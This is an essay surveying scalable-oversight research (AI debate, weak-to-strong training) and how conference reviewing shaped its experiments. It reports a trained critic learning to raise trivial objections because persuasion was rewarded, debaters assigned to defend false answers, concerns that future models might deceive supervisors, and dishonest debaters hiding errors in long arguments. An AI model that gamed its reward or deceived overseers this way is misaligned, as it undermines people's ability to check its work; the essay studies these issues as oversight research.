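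### Anthropic's debates without rebuttals

Anthropic published its 2023 update on hidden-story debates as a forum post, so it shows what a company team chose to do when it wasn't writing for conference reviewers. In the company's earlier attempts, models had ignored their opponents and become incoherent over several rounds. The team therefore had each debater write a single statement that answered likely objections, without seeing the other debater's statement.

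The debaters were copies of a model based on Claude 2. After reading both statements, the judge model produced a score for each answer. If z_A and z_B are those scores, the two debaters received these rewards:

r_A = z_A − z_B

r_B = z_B − z_A

The difference between the scores is the logarithm of the odds the judge gives to answer A. If the judge considers A 80 per cent likely, debater A receives log(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39, and debater B receives −1.39. In a second experiment, the team also trained the judge to predict the correct answers, using 1,586 questions for training and 500 for testing. For comparison, it trained a "blind" judge that saw the questions and answers but no debate.

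| Training step | Judge accuracy with debate, per cent | Blind judge accuracy, per cent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73.1 | 67.2 |
| 25 | 74.7 | 66.0 |
| 50 | 77.7 | 67.0 |

Training the judge increased debate's lead over the blind judge from 5.9 to 10.7 percentage points. Better debaters don't explain the increase, because the scores average over debaters of different strengths. The team found no strong effect of debater skill on judge accuracy, which the author, Ansh Radhakrishnan, thought was probably due to the limits of current models.

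Anthropic's team chose the same hidden stories, known answers and unaided judge that conference papers used. It expected tests with a capability gap to be more relevant to future systems, but thought tests with an information gap were "more likely to get off the ground with current models". This is good evidence that researchers had reasons to use the narrower task even when they weren't writing a conference paper.

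The update is not independent evidence, however. Radhakrishnan and two of his Anthropic colleagues, Samuel Bowman and Ethan Perez, also co-wrote Khan and colleagues' paper. Bowman had helped write the research plan behind the update, which Anthropic shared with New York University. If these researchers had learned from conference publishing what a good experiment looks like, they could have applied it to work they never submitted.

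### Training debaters by self-play

In 2024, Arnesen, Rein and Michael trained a small Meta model, Llama 3 8B, to debate QuALITY stories. The stories can exceed 10,000 tokens (words or parts of words), but the original model could process only about 8,000, so the team used a version that the company GradientAI had extended to 262,000.

The judge was GPT-4-Turbo. Before training, it agreed with consultants 72 per cent of the time, although they were right only half the time. The team corrected this by training it on human judgements from the studies by Michael et al. and Khan et al.

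The debater first learned to imitate existing transcripts, then practised against itself for two turns per debate. At each turn, it wrote two alternative speeches for the same answer, and the researchers estimated how confident each would leave the judge in that answer. They converted the two confidences, r₀ and r₁, into a target probability that the debater should prefer the first speech:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−γ(r₀ − r₁)))

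The researchers set γ to 7 for debate. If one speech leaves the judge 70 per cent confident and the other 50 per cent, the target is 1 / (1 + e^(−1.4)), or about 80 per cent. The usual version of this training method records only which speech is better, so it cannot distinguish a narrow win from a clear one. The debater's reward did not depend on which answer was correct.

On 433 test questions, judges were 4 percentage points more accurate with the fully trained debater than with one that had only imitated transcripts (p < 10⁻⁶). Training consultants to persuade the judge produced no such gain. The team introduced two stronger forms of consultancy. The table gives judge accuracy averaged over stages of training.

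| Method | What the judge sees | Accuracy, per cent |
|---|---|---|
| Single consultancy | A case for one assigned answer | 68 |
| Ensembled consultancy | A case for each answer, judged separately and then averaged | 72 |
| Double consultancy | Both cases together | 75 |
| Debate | Both cases, with a chance to reply | 77 |

Judges were nine points more accurate with debate than with single consultancy, but double consultancy, in which neither side sees the other's case, closed seven points of that gap. Judges were also just as accurate when debates had only one turn, so that neither side could reply. Arnesen and colleagues found little evidence that rebuttals affected the judge's decisions, even though the 2018 proposal depends on debaters exposing each other's errors.

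The researchers added these baselines, which made debate's advantage look smaller. This suggests that they wanted to understand the result as well as report a success, but they may also have expected reviewers to respect a demanding comparison.

The paper probably had not appeared at a main conference by August 2026, when Kenton, Janzer and colleagues cited it as a preprint but listed conferences for Khan and colleagues' paper and for the 2024 study by Kenton, Siegel and colleagues. The citation does not show whether a conference rejected the paper or its authors never submitted it.

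Michael said in 2024 that language models were still poor at judging and debating. He expected debate training to require as much human feedback and investment as companies already put into training chatbots, and thought organisations with large resources might be best able to do it. Two years later, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues trained a much more capable debater at Google DeepMind. They used a Gemini model and the company's own mathematics problems and training algorithm, so outside researchers can test the idea but cannot repeat the experiment exactly.

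### Who hosted and paid for the work

Universities and companies both supported research on debate, often within the same project.

| Paper | Where the authors worked | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues | University College London, Speechmatics, MATS, Anthropic, Redwood Research and FAR AI | A British research council, Effective Ventures, University College London, MATS, Anthropic and FAR AI, with model access from OpenAI and Anthropic |
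| Arnesen and colleagues | New York University | Eric and Wendy Schmidt, Open Philanthropy and the US National Science Foundation, with OpenAI credits and other help from the university and Constellation |
| Elasky and colleagues | Palaestra Research, with one independent author | Coefficient Giving, with credits from Thinking Machines |
| Kenton, Janzer and colleagues | Google DeepMind | The company's models, data and training method |

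MATS, a programme that trains new AI safety researchers under experienced mentors, paid John Hughes and Valentine for part of their work with Akbir Khan, who led the project from University College London. Radhakrishnan, Bowman and Perez advised them. The companies influenced this paper through advice, money and model access, but university and MATS researchers did most of the work.

Burns and colleagues did their weak-to-strong research at OpenAI. Their first experiments relied on the company's own models and private data, so no outside group could have run them.

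Researchers can still study debate without a laboratory's help if they do not train the models. Carro and colleagues mostly worked at universities and public research institutes, many of them in Argentina. They used commercially available models to generate debates, then collected 507 decisions from people and more than 75,000 from language models.

These records show who made the work possible, but not whether any funder asked for a particular task or result. A company could influence the research without asking for anything, because its choice of which models to release limits what outsiders can test.

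### Grants for weak-to-strong research

The evidence that a laboratory promoted a subject is more direct for weak-to-strong research. In December 2023, the month Burns and colleagues released their preprint, OpenAI offered $10 million through its *Superalignment Fast Grants* for work on controlling superhuman AI systems. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, was a partner in the programme. According to a commenter on the forum post *OpenAI's Superalignment team has opened Fast Grants*, at least half the money came from the philanthropic organisation Schmidt Futures.

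University laboratories, charities and individuals could apply for $100,000 to $2 million. Graduate students could receive $150,000 for one year, half as a stipend and half for computing and research costs. OpenAI listed weak-to-strong generalization first among its subjects, then interpretability (the study of how models work internally) and scalable oversight. Collin Burns and Pavel Izmailov, listed first and second on the weak-to-strong paper, contributed to the announcement.

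OpenAI introduced a research problem and offered to pay others to work on it. Applicants needed no experience in alignment, and the company promised decisions within four weeks of the deadline. A student could get money before doing any experiments, whereas conference reviewers judge only finished work. The grants may therefore have drawn people to the subject before reviewers had any influence.

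The announcement does not show how much money went to weak-to-strong projects, because applicants could propose work on many other subjects. It also did not require a particular dataset or score. The grants might explain why more researchers took up weak-to-strong training, but not why they measured it on questions with known answers.

### Two explanations for the same history

Authors who expect reviewers to prefer positive results may drop a failing task before anyone reviews it. Khan and colleagues tried debate without hidden information for only a few weeks. The models may have been too weak for it, or the team may have stopped early because they expected a more publishable result from QuALITY, or both.

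In *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, written before these experiments, Bowman described a plan to use debaters with "some information advantage or skill advantage" over the judge. The plan shows that the group did not start with a preference for hidden texts alone, but not why the experiments on skill were dropped.

Dated notes or messages from the project would be the most direct evidence. They might show whether the team stopped because the arguments were useless or because it doubted a paper about them would be accepted. Interviews would be less reliable, since researchers may not remember or recognise how much they were thinking about reviewers.

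Another test would be to rerun the dropped tasks with 2023 models. Valentine thought debate might still have worked with better instructions or more selection among arguments. If a new team made it work after a few more months, the weakness of the models could not fully explain why the first team stopped. If a determined effort also failed, the model-ability explanation would be more convincing.

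Some evidence indicates that the models were more capable than Khan and colleagues' early tests suggested. In 2024, Charlie George and two co-authors reported on a forum that GPT-3.5, the judge that had given Khan and colleagues no clear signal, could supervise debates between GPT-4o models on knowledge questions. However, GPT-4o was newer than the debaters Khan's team had used, and Michael called the results very preliminary.

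It would also help to compare all the experiments, including abandoned ones, from teams that planned to submit to conferences and teams that did not. If both groups dropped the same tasks at the same rate, reviewers would be a less likely reason for dropping them. Anthropic's update provides one such comparison, but its team overlapped too much with Khan and colleagues for the comparison to be conclusive.

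The release of stronger models provides another test. If weak models were the obstacle, researchers should have returned to debates without hidden texts once stronger models appeared, whether or not they wrote for conferences. If reviewers were the obstacle, researchers should have returned to them mainly in forum posts and preprints, or after the conferences changed their rules.

### The return of debate without hidden texts

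In 2024, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues returned to MMLU, GPQA and TruthfulQA and got mostly disappointing results when no information was hidden from the judge. By 2026, Elasky and colleagues had much stronger models. The table shows how often each model solved the problems alone and how much the judge's macro-F1 changed when a critic joined the consultant.

| Task | Debater | Judge | Debater alone, per cent | Judge alone, per cent | Change with a critic, points |
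|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5 | 12.5 | +14.0 |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.5 | 28.8 | +15.7 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 73.7 | 65.2 | +14.0 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 67.7 | 59.0 | +1.4 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 65.2 | 52.0 | −0.2 |

A large gap between debater and judge did not guarantee that debate would help. The last pair had a gap of 13.2 points and gained nothing, while Qwen3.5-122B and its judge had a gap of 8.5 points and gained 14. The judges that gained nothing were the ones that tended not to check the critic's claims. This fits what Khan and colleagues suspected in 2023, that weak judges could not make good use of a debate.

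Michael questioned whether this was a test of debate, since the critic could agree with the proposed solution. He thought it was closer to giving a grader extra help, and he worried that macro-F1 might favour debate. Elasky and colleagues replied by calculating the scores of judges who guessed at random but approved as many solutions as the real ones. For Qwen3.5-122B and its judge, these scores were 0.498 with debate and 0.487 with consultancy, a difference of about one point, compared with the actual gain of 14 points. A bias in macro-F1 therefore does not explain this result, but Michael's doubt about whether the experiment tested debate remains.

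Newer models still avoided defending false positions unless instructions or training changed this. Carro and colleagues had to instruct Claude Opus 4.5 to keep to an assigned line of reasoning because they feared that two truthful debaters would drift towards the same answer. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues found that their critic often conceded early in training, a behaviour that had troubled Khan and colleagues, but rarely did so by the end. Its instructions told it to confirm correct solutions, but it received more reward for persuading the judge that solutions were wrong. It also learned to raise trivial objections.

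Researchers mostly did not return to the datasets Khan and colleagues had dropped. By 2026, researchers needed harder problems, and Elasky and colleagues dropped even the programming test HumanEval+ because their models had nearly mastered it. In 2023, debaters had known too little to argue well about GPQA.

Debates without hidden texts returned after stronger models arrived, both in preprints and in a paper that NeurIPS accepted. This fits the explanation based on model ability better than the one based on reviewers. But the two studies that reported positive results with model judges were preprints, while the NeurIPS paper reported gains mainly for human judges. Three studies are too few to show whether reviewers treated this work differently.

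## What reviews and reviewing rules asked of oversight papers

Conferences deserve credit for making oversight testable, or blame for narrowing it, only if their reviewers asked for benchmarks and baselines. Published reviews are the best evidence of what reviewers asked for. The direct evidence here is three reviews of one weak-to-strong paper. It includes no reviews of debate papers, although NeurIPS's policy makes the reviews of the 2024 study by Kenton, Siegel and colleagues public. Three reviews can show that reviewers made certain requests, but not how often reviewers make them. Reviewing rules and large studies of machine learning reviews give some idea of whether such requests are unusual.

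### Three reviews of a weak-to-strong paper

*Strong Empowered and Aligned Weak Mastered Annotation for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2024) proposed a way to improve the labels that a weak model produces for a strong one. For each example, the strong model writes a short decision tree of relevant principles. The weak model picks the most informative parts of the tree and uses them to choose the better of two responses. The team tested the method on six datasets and submitted the paper to the AI alignment track of the 2025 Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) conference. The review thread is on Li's personal website.

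One reviewer found the general idea compelling but tentatively recommended rejection, largely because the paper did not compare its decision trees with a much simpler way to use the strong model's knowledge, which is to ask it to reason step by step. Without that comparison, the reviewer could not tell whether the trees had any particular benefit.

Li and colleagues replied on November 29, 2024, three days after the review, with results for three versions of the simpler prompt. They also added a debate method, which another reviewer had asked for. The table gives the average label quality across the six datasets, in per cent.

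| Method | Label quality |
|---|---|
| Decision trees | 66.3 |
| Step-by-step prompt | 57.2 |
| Step-by-step prompt with principles | 56.1 |
| Step-by-step prompt with principles and definitions | 55.9 |
| Debate | 50.5 |

The first reviewer then raised the score to 6, "marginally above acceptance threshold", citing the new baselines and more careful wording. The record therefore connects a reviewer's request to a new experiment and a better score. No such record exists for the baselines that Khan and colleagues used.

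The same reviewer also questioned the paper's claim that some earlier methods fail because a strong model without alignment training does not understand human values. The reviewer thought it more likely that the strong model was copying the weak model's mistakes. The authors replaced the strong model with an aligned version and reported that risky corrections fell by an average of 1.6 per cent. This drop is small enough that the reviewer's explanation could still be right.

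A second reviewer, who claimed to be very familiar with the literature, gave the paper a 5, just below the threshold. This reviewer complained that the authors had ignored research on scalable oversight and should have discussed or compared their work with papers including *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* and Khan and colleagues' paper. The authors answered by reporting a result for debate, which was about as good as guessing between two responses. Either debate suits these tasks badly or the team implemented it poorly. Authors who add a rival method in a few days to satisfy a reviewer have little incentive to make it work well.

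The second reviewer also wanted tests on the datasets that OpenAI released with its weak-to-strong code. The authors declined, arguing that OpenAI had also turned its datasets into choices between two answers, and that their own tasks already ranged from question answering to summarisation. They later asked whether this had settled the reviewer's concerns, but the reviewer did not reply in the thread and the score stayed at 5.

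The third reviewer gave a 6 and suggested a simpler method, more analysis of the weak model's performance, and tests on other kinds of tasks, such as image classification. AAAI accepted the paper as a poster on December 14, though the authors had added no new tasks.

| Request | Reviewers | Authors' response |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger baselines | Two | New results for simpler prompts and debate |
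| More tasks or datasets | Two | An argument that the tasks were broad enough |
| More evidence about the method or its labels | Three | A test with an aligned model, and ratings of the decision trees by GPT-4o |
| More realism | One | A promise of future work |
| Human judges | None | None |

Reviewers judged novelty mainly by comparison with earlier work. The first reviewer considered the approach familiar in alignment research but new to weak-to-strong training, while the second thought researchers had already studied it extensively.

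The first reviewer raised the score before making the request for realism. In Li and colleagues' experiments, the strong model always tries to apply the right principles, but a future model might try to deceive its supervisor. The reviewer pointed out that debate researchers allow for this in consultancy by randomly assigning the consultant a right or wrong answer. The reviewer asked the authors only to acknowledge the problem, and suggested that later researchers could test the decision trees in consultancy and debate.

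Michael and colleagues introduced consultancy in 2023, and by the end of 2024 a reviewer was using it to judge a paper on a different method. The second reviewer wanted authors to use datasets that OpenAI had chosen. Both reviewers applied standards that oversight researchers had already set. This fits the view that laboratories and model ability determine the research agenda, but it also shows how reviewers can spread a laboratory's choices to researchers who might have chosen differently.

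These reviewers may not be typical even of people who review oversight papers. They worked for an alignment track, where people are more likely to know the debate literature, and the thread is public because an author of an accepted paper chose to post it.

### Two abstracts for one NeurIPS paper

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues have different abstracts on the conference's event page and in the proceedings, possibly because of review. On the event page, they report that judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy on tasks with no artificial limits on the judge. They present this as evidence that debate can bridge many kinds of capability gap, and do not mention the naive judge.

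In the proceedings abstract, Kenton and colleagues name a third condition, in which the judge "just answers outright without the AI". Debate did not consistently beat this baseline, so including it gives readers a fairer idea of what the researchers tested.

Neither page gives a reason for the difference. A reviewer may have asked the authors to add the baseline or make it more prominent. The authors may equally have rewritten the abstract on their own initiative, leaving an older text on the event page. If a reviewer did ask for the change, then review made the evidence for debate look weaker and more accurate.

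### What the review forms reward

Review forms for the main conferences seldom mention baselines by name. In 2025, ICML asked its reviewers whether "clear and convincing evidence" supported a paper's claims and whether they had checked the design of the experiments. ICLR told its 2026 reviewers that a lack of state-of-the-art results was not by itself grounds for rejection.

The scoring scales give evaluation more weight. NeurIPS's *2025 Reviewer Guidelines* use "limited evaluation" as the example of a weakness for both borderline scores and require "exceptionally strong evaluation" for the top score. In 2026, ICML similarly gave limited evaluation as an example of what might hold a paper to a weak accept, and weak evaluation as a possible reason to reject it. Neither conference defined how much evaluation is enough, so reviewers have to decide. Since most earlier papers in the field used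 QuALITY, the obvious way is to look for QuALITY or something like it.

AISTATS, a conference on AI and statistics, was more explicit. Its 2026 form lists a well-supported empirical improvement "with appropriate baselines/statistics" as one example of a significant contribution.

Some reviewing rules make careful comparisons easier to publish. NeurIPS in 2025 and ICML in 2026 both told reviewers that new insight from evaluating existing methods is as valuable as a new method. They also said authors should be "rewarded rather than punished" for being open about limitations. A study like the one by Kenton and colleagues, which tested known protocols on more tasks and found mixed results, could do well under these criteria.

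Other rules probably favour extending an experiment over rethinking it. ICLR lets reviewers request new experiments but says these should be limited in scope and should not significantly change the paper. Under this rule, a reviewer of a paper on debates where the text is hidden from the judge could reasonably ask for a second reading dataset. Asking for a new experiment in which the judge sees everything but reasons less well than the debaters would go well beyond the rule, even if that experiment mattered more.

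In 2026, ICLR did not require authors to compare their work with preprints or with papers published in the two months before the deadline. Once a debate paper had been published at a conference for longer than that, the exemption no longer covered it. The debate and weak-to-strong papers published at ICML in 2024 may therefore have raised the number of baselines that reviewers could expect from later authors.

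One of the sample reviews that ICLR offers as a model recommends rejecting a reinforcement learning paper, partly because the reviewer suspects that the authors did not tune the rival method properly. The same objection could apply to a debate baseline added in three days. The reviewer also criticises the authors for relying on a workshop paper whose conference version ICLR had rejected, saying "that is not work to build upon". The reviewer objects mainly to the serious problems that earlier reviewers had found, but someone who took the example as a general warning about workshop papers might discount the two negative debate studies of 2022, which appeared only at workshops.

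### New categories at NeurIPS in 2026

In 2026, authors had to choose a contribution type when they submitted to the NeurIPS main track, and the type is fixed after submission. NeurIPS (2026) said it wanted to encourage a diversity of papers. Reviewers use the same form for every type but interpret the criteria differently for each. Papers whose main contribution is a new evaluation or dataset go to a separate track, which has its own guidelines.

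The table matches some of these options to earlier oversight papers. Each match is only a judgement about which option would have suited the paper, since none of the authors had the choice.

| Option | What NeurIPS wants | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| Theory | Correct proofs, with no experiments necessary | Brown-Cohen and colleagues' 2024 debate protocol |
| Concept and Feasibility | A highly novel idea too large to validate in one paper | Irving and colleagues' 2018 debate proposal |
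| Negative Results | A surprising negative result that changes how people see an important question | Parrish and colleagues' 2022 studies |
| Evaluations and Datasets track | A new way of measuring something | Sudhir and colleagues' agent score difference |

NeurIPS gives a 2017 paper on capsule networks, a new design for neural networks, as an example for its Concept and Feasibility category. It reported promising results on tasks based on MNIST without trying to explore everything the design could do. Irving and colleagues also tested a very broad idea on MNIST digits, but their proposal would still have had to meet a high standard, because NeurIPS reserves the category for ideas that could change how researchers approach a problem.

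The Negative Results category is also demanding. NeurIPS says that researchers must support a negative result with deeper analysis and that it must contradict a popular belief, not just their own hopes for the experiment. Parrish and colleagues looked for explanations, such as short time limits and mistrustful judges. But in 2022 so few people had tested debate on human judges that a reviewer could have doubted whether there was a popular belief to contradict.

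Others asked less of papers. *Position: Embracing Negative Results in Machine Learning* (ICML 2024) argues that researchers rely too heavily on predictive performance to decide whether a method has value, and that the field should welcome negative results. It defines a negative result as a failure to reject the usual null hypothesis, for example that a new method is no better than an old one. By that definition, several of Kenton and colleagues' comparisons between debate and the naive judge were negative results. A 2026 workshop on language model failures told reviewers in its *Reviewer guidelines* to assess how clearly and thoroughly a paper investigates a failure and whether it offers new insights.

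The new NeurIPS categories cannot explain what debate researchers did before 2026. They may affect what researchers submit from now on, but a category helps only if reviewers apply its criteria. Finding out whether they did will require reading the reviews of papers submitted under each category.

### What reviewers criticise in other papers

Reviewers were asking for strong baselines before oversight papers reached the main machine learning conferences. *Does My Rebuttal Matter?* (2019) examined about 300 criticisms from reviews at a major natural language processing conference. Most concerned evaluation and analysis, including missing baselines, too few comparisons, and no significance tests or human evaluation. The requests that Li and colleagues received were therefore ordinary, and a debate researcher with some publishing experience could have predicted them.

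Kargaran, Nikeghbal and colleagues (2025) conducted a much larger study, *Insights from the ICLR Peer Review and Rebuttal Process*, using about 75,000 reviews of 19,000 papers submitted to ICLR for 2024 and 2025. They used a language model to sort the comments. Reviewers tended to criticize low-rated papers for their writing, experiments and methods, and praised high-rated papers for novelty and sound methods.

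They also saved the scores from before and after the authors replied. OpenReview displays only the final version of a review, so later readers normally cannot see what a reviewer first thought. In Li and colleagues' thread, for example, readers can still see the first reviewer's original recommendation, because the reviewer added an update beneath it, but not the original score.

| | ICLR 2024 | ICLR 2025 |
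|---|---|---|
| Review scores that stayed the same, per cent | 81 | 75 |
| Review scores that rose, per cent | 17 | 23 |
| Acceptance rate of papers whose average score rose, per cent | 57.6 | 55.7 |
| Acceptance rate of papers whose average score stayed the same, per cent | 12.4 | 7.8 |

Most reviewers did not change their scores. The most common change was from 5 to 6, where decisions are most uncertain, so authors had good reason to try to persuade reviewers. Replies that offered evidence were more likely to precede a higher score than vague or generic defences. This gives authors an incentive to run the experiments that reviewers request, though the study could not show that the evidence caused the increases. Better papers may receive higher scores and also have authors who are better able to answer criticism. Kargaran and colleagues noted that they could not tell whether improvements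 in a revised paper came from the reviews, the exchange that followed or something else.

Reviewers also listed weaknesses in papers that were accepted, so a criticism was not necessarily a condition of acceptance. *PRAIB* (2026), a benchmark for reviews written with the help of language models, includes an analysis of 804 human reviews from ICLR and NeurIPS in 2025. These reviews listed an average of 5.6 weaknesses and 3.7 strengths. The average number of weaknesses was 5.9 for rejected papers and 5.2 for accepted ones. A request for another dataset in a public review may therefore have decided the outcome, or it may have been one of several less important criticisms.

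### The values in machine learning papers

Authors usually present their work in terms of performance. *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics* (2022) reports a study of 100 highly cited machine learning papers in which performance was the value authors appealed to most often, appearing in 87 per cent of the papers. It argues that this emphasis reinforces itself by influencing which directions other researchers take.

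Birhane's thesis *Automating Ambiguity* (2022) describes the same research in more detail. Building on past work was the second most common value, and novelty was the sixth. Authors mostly stressed the novelty of a method or a theoretical result, and sought to establish themselves by meeting the research community's norms more than by what happens when people use their systems.

If debate researchers absorbed these norms, they would have looked for a score and a comparison without any reviewer telling them to. But the 100 papers were highly cited, so they represent what the field rewarded rather than everything it produced, and the study did not analyse reviews. *Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields* (2025), which also deals with what authors write, identifies ten common values from a reading of 100 abstracts. They include performance,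 novelty, understanding a phenomenon, generalizability and effects on society. An oversight researcher could appeal to any of these, though performance is the easiest to put in a table.

### How often two committees agree

Even a complete set of reviews for one paper would show only what a few people thought of it. NeurIPS has twice measured how much a paper's acceptance depends on who reviews it. In 2014, two committees separately reviewed the same 166 papers and disagreed on whether to accept 43 of them (25.9 per cent). *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021) reports that in this experiment the committees agreed on only about half of the papers they accepted. Two committees choosing at random would have agreed on about 23.5 per cent.

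Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, reported on a larger version from 2021. They assigned two committees to each of 882 papers without telling the reviewers. The committees disagreed about 203 papers, or 23.0 per cent. Each accepted about 22.7 per cent of the papers, so if they had chosen at random, they would have disagreed on

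2 × 0.227 × (1 − 0.227) = 0.351,

or 35.1 per cent. Real committees were more consistent than chance, but far from unanimous.

The disagreement rate is higher among accepted papers. One committee accepted 206 papers and the other accepted 195. In 203 of these 401 acceptances, or 50.6 per cent, the other committee rejected the paper. Of the papers that one committee rejected, the other accepted 14.9 per cent. On 24 papers, both committees were unanimous but reached opposite decisions.

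The two NeurIPS committees were least consistent in choosing papers for orals or spotlights. One recommended 29 papers and the other 25, and only three were on both lists. The orals that ICML gave Khan and colleagues and Burns and colleagues in 2024 are therefore weak evidence that reviewers have similar tastes, though ICML's process may have been more consistent than NeurIPS's.

The same caution applies to NeurIPS's decisions to accept two debate studies with mixed results, since different reviewers might have rejected either one. A single rejection of a debate paper without a standard benchmark would be equally weak evidence. Researchers would need to compare many submissions with and without standard benchmarks to detect a preference for benchmarks amid this much noise.

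Beygelzimer and colleagues also surveyed authors before the decisions. The median author gave a paper a 70 per cent chance of acceptance, but only about a quarter of papers got in. Authors are evidently poor at predicting whether reviewers will like their work. They may still know what reviewers usually ask for, and their beliefs about reviewers can influence their experiments just as much when those beliefs are wrong.

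### The missing reviews of rejected papers

Most reviews that could reveal discouragement are private. Paper Copilot's *NeurIPS 2025 Venue Overview* counts 5,526 papers with public reviews, of which 5,275 were accepted and 251 rejected. If NeurIPS accepted about the same share of submissions as in 2024, it rejected roughly 15,000 papers in 2025, and fewer than 2 per cent of those have public reviews. Their authors chose to publish the reviews and may differ from other rejected authors.

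Suppose reviewers ask ten teams to test their oversight methods on questions with known answers. Four teams can do so, and the conference accepts their papers. The other six study questions that have no answer key, and the conference rejects their papers for lacking the test. If only the accepted papers' reviews are public, readers would see four reasonable requests that led to better papers but none of the rejections, and might conclude that reviewers had only helped.

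ICLR publishes reviews of rejected papers as well as accepted ones. Paper Copilot's *ICLR 2026 statistics* lists 5,340 accepted papers, 8,418 rejected and 5,134 withdrawn. A researcher could collect every debate and weak-to-strong submission from 2025 and 2026, record what each reviewer requested, and check whether papers without a standard benchmark did worse than similar papers with one. The comparison would need to account for the number of weaknesses in each review and the quality of the work.

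ICLR (2026) reported a security incident at OpenReview that exposed reviewers' identities and disrupted the discussion period. The 2026 scores are therefore a less reliable guide to how reviewers responded to new experiments than the scores from 2024 or 2025.

Kargaran and colleagues point out that ICLR's openness protects studies of its reviews from survivorship bias, the error of drawing conclusions only from the cases that succeeded. This protection covers only submitted papers. If a team abandons an experiment because it expects reviewers to dislike it, there is no review to study.

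## What became of oversight questions without a standard benchmark

ICML and NeurIPS both accepted theoretical work on oversight in 2024, although such work does not report judge accuracy as the usual experiment does. This is some evidence that the conferences did not narrow oversight research. If they had, questions that did not suit the usual experiment should have been missing from their main programmes or reached them late.

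### Debate between limited debaters

In their 2018 proof, Irving and colleagues assumed debaters with unlimited computing power. In the prime-counting game, for example, Alice must already know how many primes there are below a very large number. Real models have limited computing power, so an honest debater might lose because it cannot do the computation needed to win. Brown-Cohen and colleagues removed this assumption in the theory paper that ICML accepted. In their version, doubly-efficient debate, the honest debater needs only polynomial time and wins even if its opponent has unlimited time.

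Brown-Cohen and colleagues' main example is a model that drafts long contracts. A misplaced comma can cost millions, but paying experts to read every draft during training would be far too expensive. They represent human judgement as an oracle, a black box that answers questions without revealing how. The debaters predict the oracle's answers from what they have learned about people, so people only have to answer the judge's questions. In outline, one debater sets out the steps behind its answer, the other disputes a step, and a person rules on that step.

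For a task that takes T steps and S units of memory, they proved that the debaters need about T log T steps and the judge about S log T, ignoring constant factors. The number of questions put to a person is fixed. A task of a million steps would take a debater something like 20 million steps, since log₂ 1,000,000 is about 20, but would need no more human judgements than a task of a thousand steps. They also proved theorems that allow for people who answer the same question differently on different occasions, and checked the main one in the proof assistant Lean.

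Earlier results from complexity theory let a weak verifier check the work of a single powerful prover, but they fail when the work depends on an oracle, or black box, so debate adds an opponent. Because debate assumes two equally able models, one of them truthful, Chen, Kalai and Xi looked for cases where one prover is enough in *How to Avoid Debate* (2026). They showed that this works if the final answer would stay the same even if a small share of the oracle's answers were wrong. The verifier can then check a random sample of those answers. If 1 per cent are wrong, 300 random checks will miss all of them only about 5 per cent of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05).

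Doubly-efficient debate requires the debater to write out its reasoning in enough detail that a person with unlimited time could check all of it. The theorem does not apply to a model that reaches a correct answer but cannot write out the reasoning behind it.

The paper appeared as a preprint in November 2023 and at ICML eight months later, so the lack of a benchmark did not delay it. This is evidence against the view that conferences rejected work they could not score. But reviewers could check its proofs by reading them, so its acceptance is weak evidence of how they would treat an experiment without known answers.

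### Measuring a gain by disagreement

Weak-to-strong training also acquired a theory. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, a NeurIPS paper, asked why a student should outperform the supervisor whose labels it learns from. Their answer depends on the misfit, which is how far the strong model's predictions remain from the weak labels after training. If d is the average squared difference between two sets of predictions, then

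d(strong, truth) ≤ d(weak, truth) − d(strong, weak)

The last term is the misfit, or how much the strong model disagrees with the weak model that supervises it. The strong model's error is lower than the weak model's by at least this amount. For example, if the weak model's error is 0.30 and the misfit is 0.10, the strong model's error is at most 0.20.

Charikar and colleagues give a geometric proof, which assumes that the functions the strong model can learn form a convex set, meaning that any blend of two of them is also in the set. This holds when developers retrain only the last linear layer of a network. Training on weak labels picks the point in the set nearest to the weak model. If the true function is also in the set, the lines from that point to the weak model and to the true function meet at an angle of at least 90 degrees, and a version of Pythagoras's theorem gives the inequality.

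Burns and colleagues had already seen larger gains where the two models disagreed more. The theorem might also make it possible to work without an answer key, because calculating the misfit requires only the weak labels and the strong model's predictions. But the guarantee holds only if the strong model can represent the truth, or nearly so, and nobody can confirm that without knowing some answers. If that condition isn't met, a large misfit could mean that the strong model has failed to learn the task. Charikar and colleagues suggest choosing the weak supervisor with the smallest difference between its error and its misfit, but measuring the error also requires known answers.

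Charikar and colleagues tested the theorem on artificial and real data and found that the gain closely matched the misfit. Their proof covers predictions of numbers, whereas most of the tasks Burns and colleagues used involve choosing between categories. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extended the theorem to such choices. ICLR published *Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2025), which sets out a general framework for training a limited but trusted verifier to deal with powerful, untrusted provers. All three conferences were therefore willing to accept theory about weak supervisors. Charikar and colleagues' paper is weaker evidence of this than the paper on doubly-efficient debate, because reviewers may have valued its experiments as much as its theorem.

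### Errors hidden in long arguments

In a 2020 forum post, *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano described what they called the obfuscated arguments problem, which they had found by having people debate physics questions in front of human judges. A dishonest debater could build a long argument that contained a fatal error without either side knowing where it was. The honest debater could say only that each step had a small chance of being wrong.

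Barnes and Christiano illustrated the problem with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two primes. The dishonest debater says that the number is prime because it has no factor below some value and none above it. One of these claims must be false, but an honest debater who could always tell which one could also find the factors, which is extremely hard for a number that size. Barnes and Christiano did not expect this particular argument to fool anyone, because a judge could see that it depends on a hard problem, but the physics arguments were harder to tell from honest ones.

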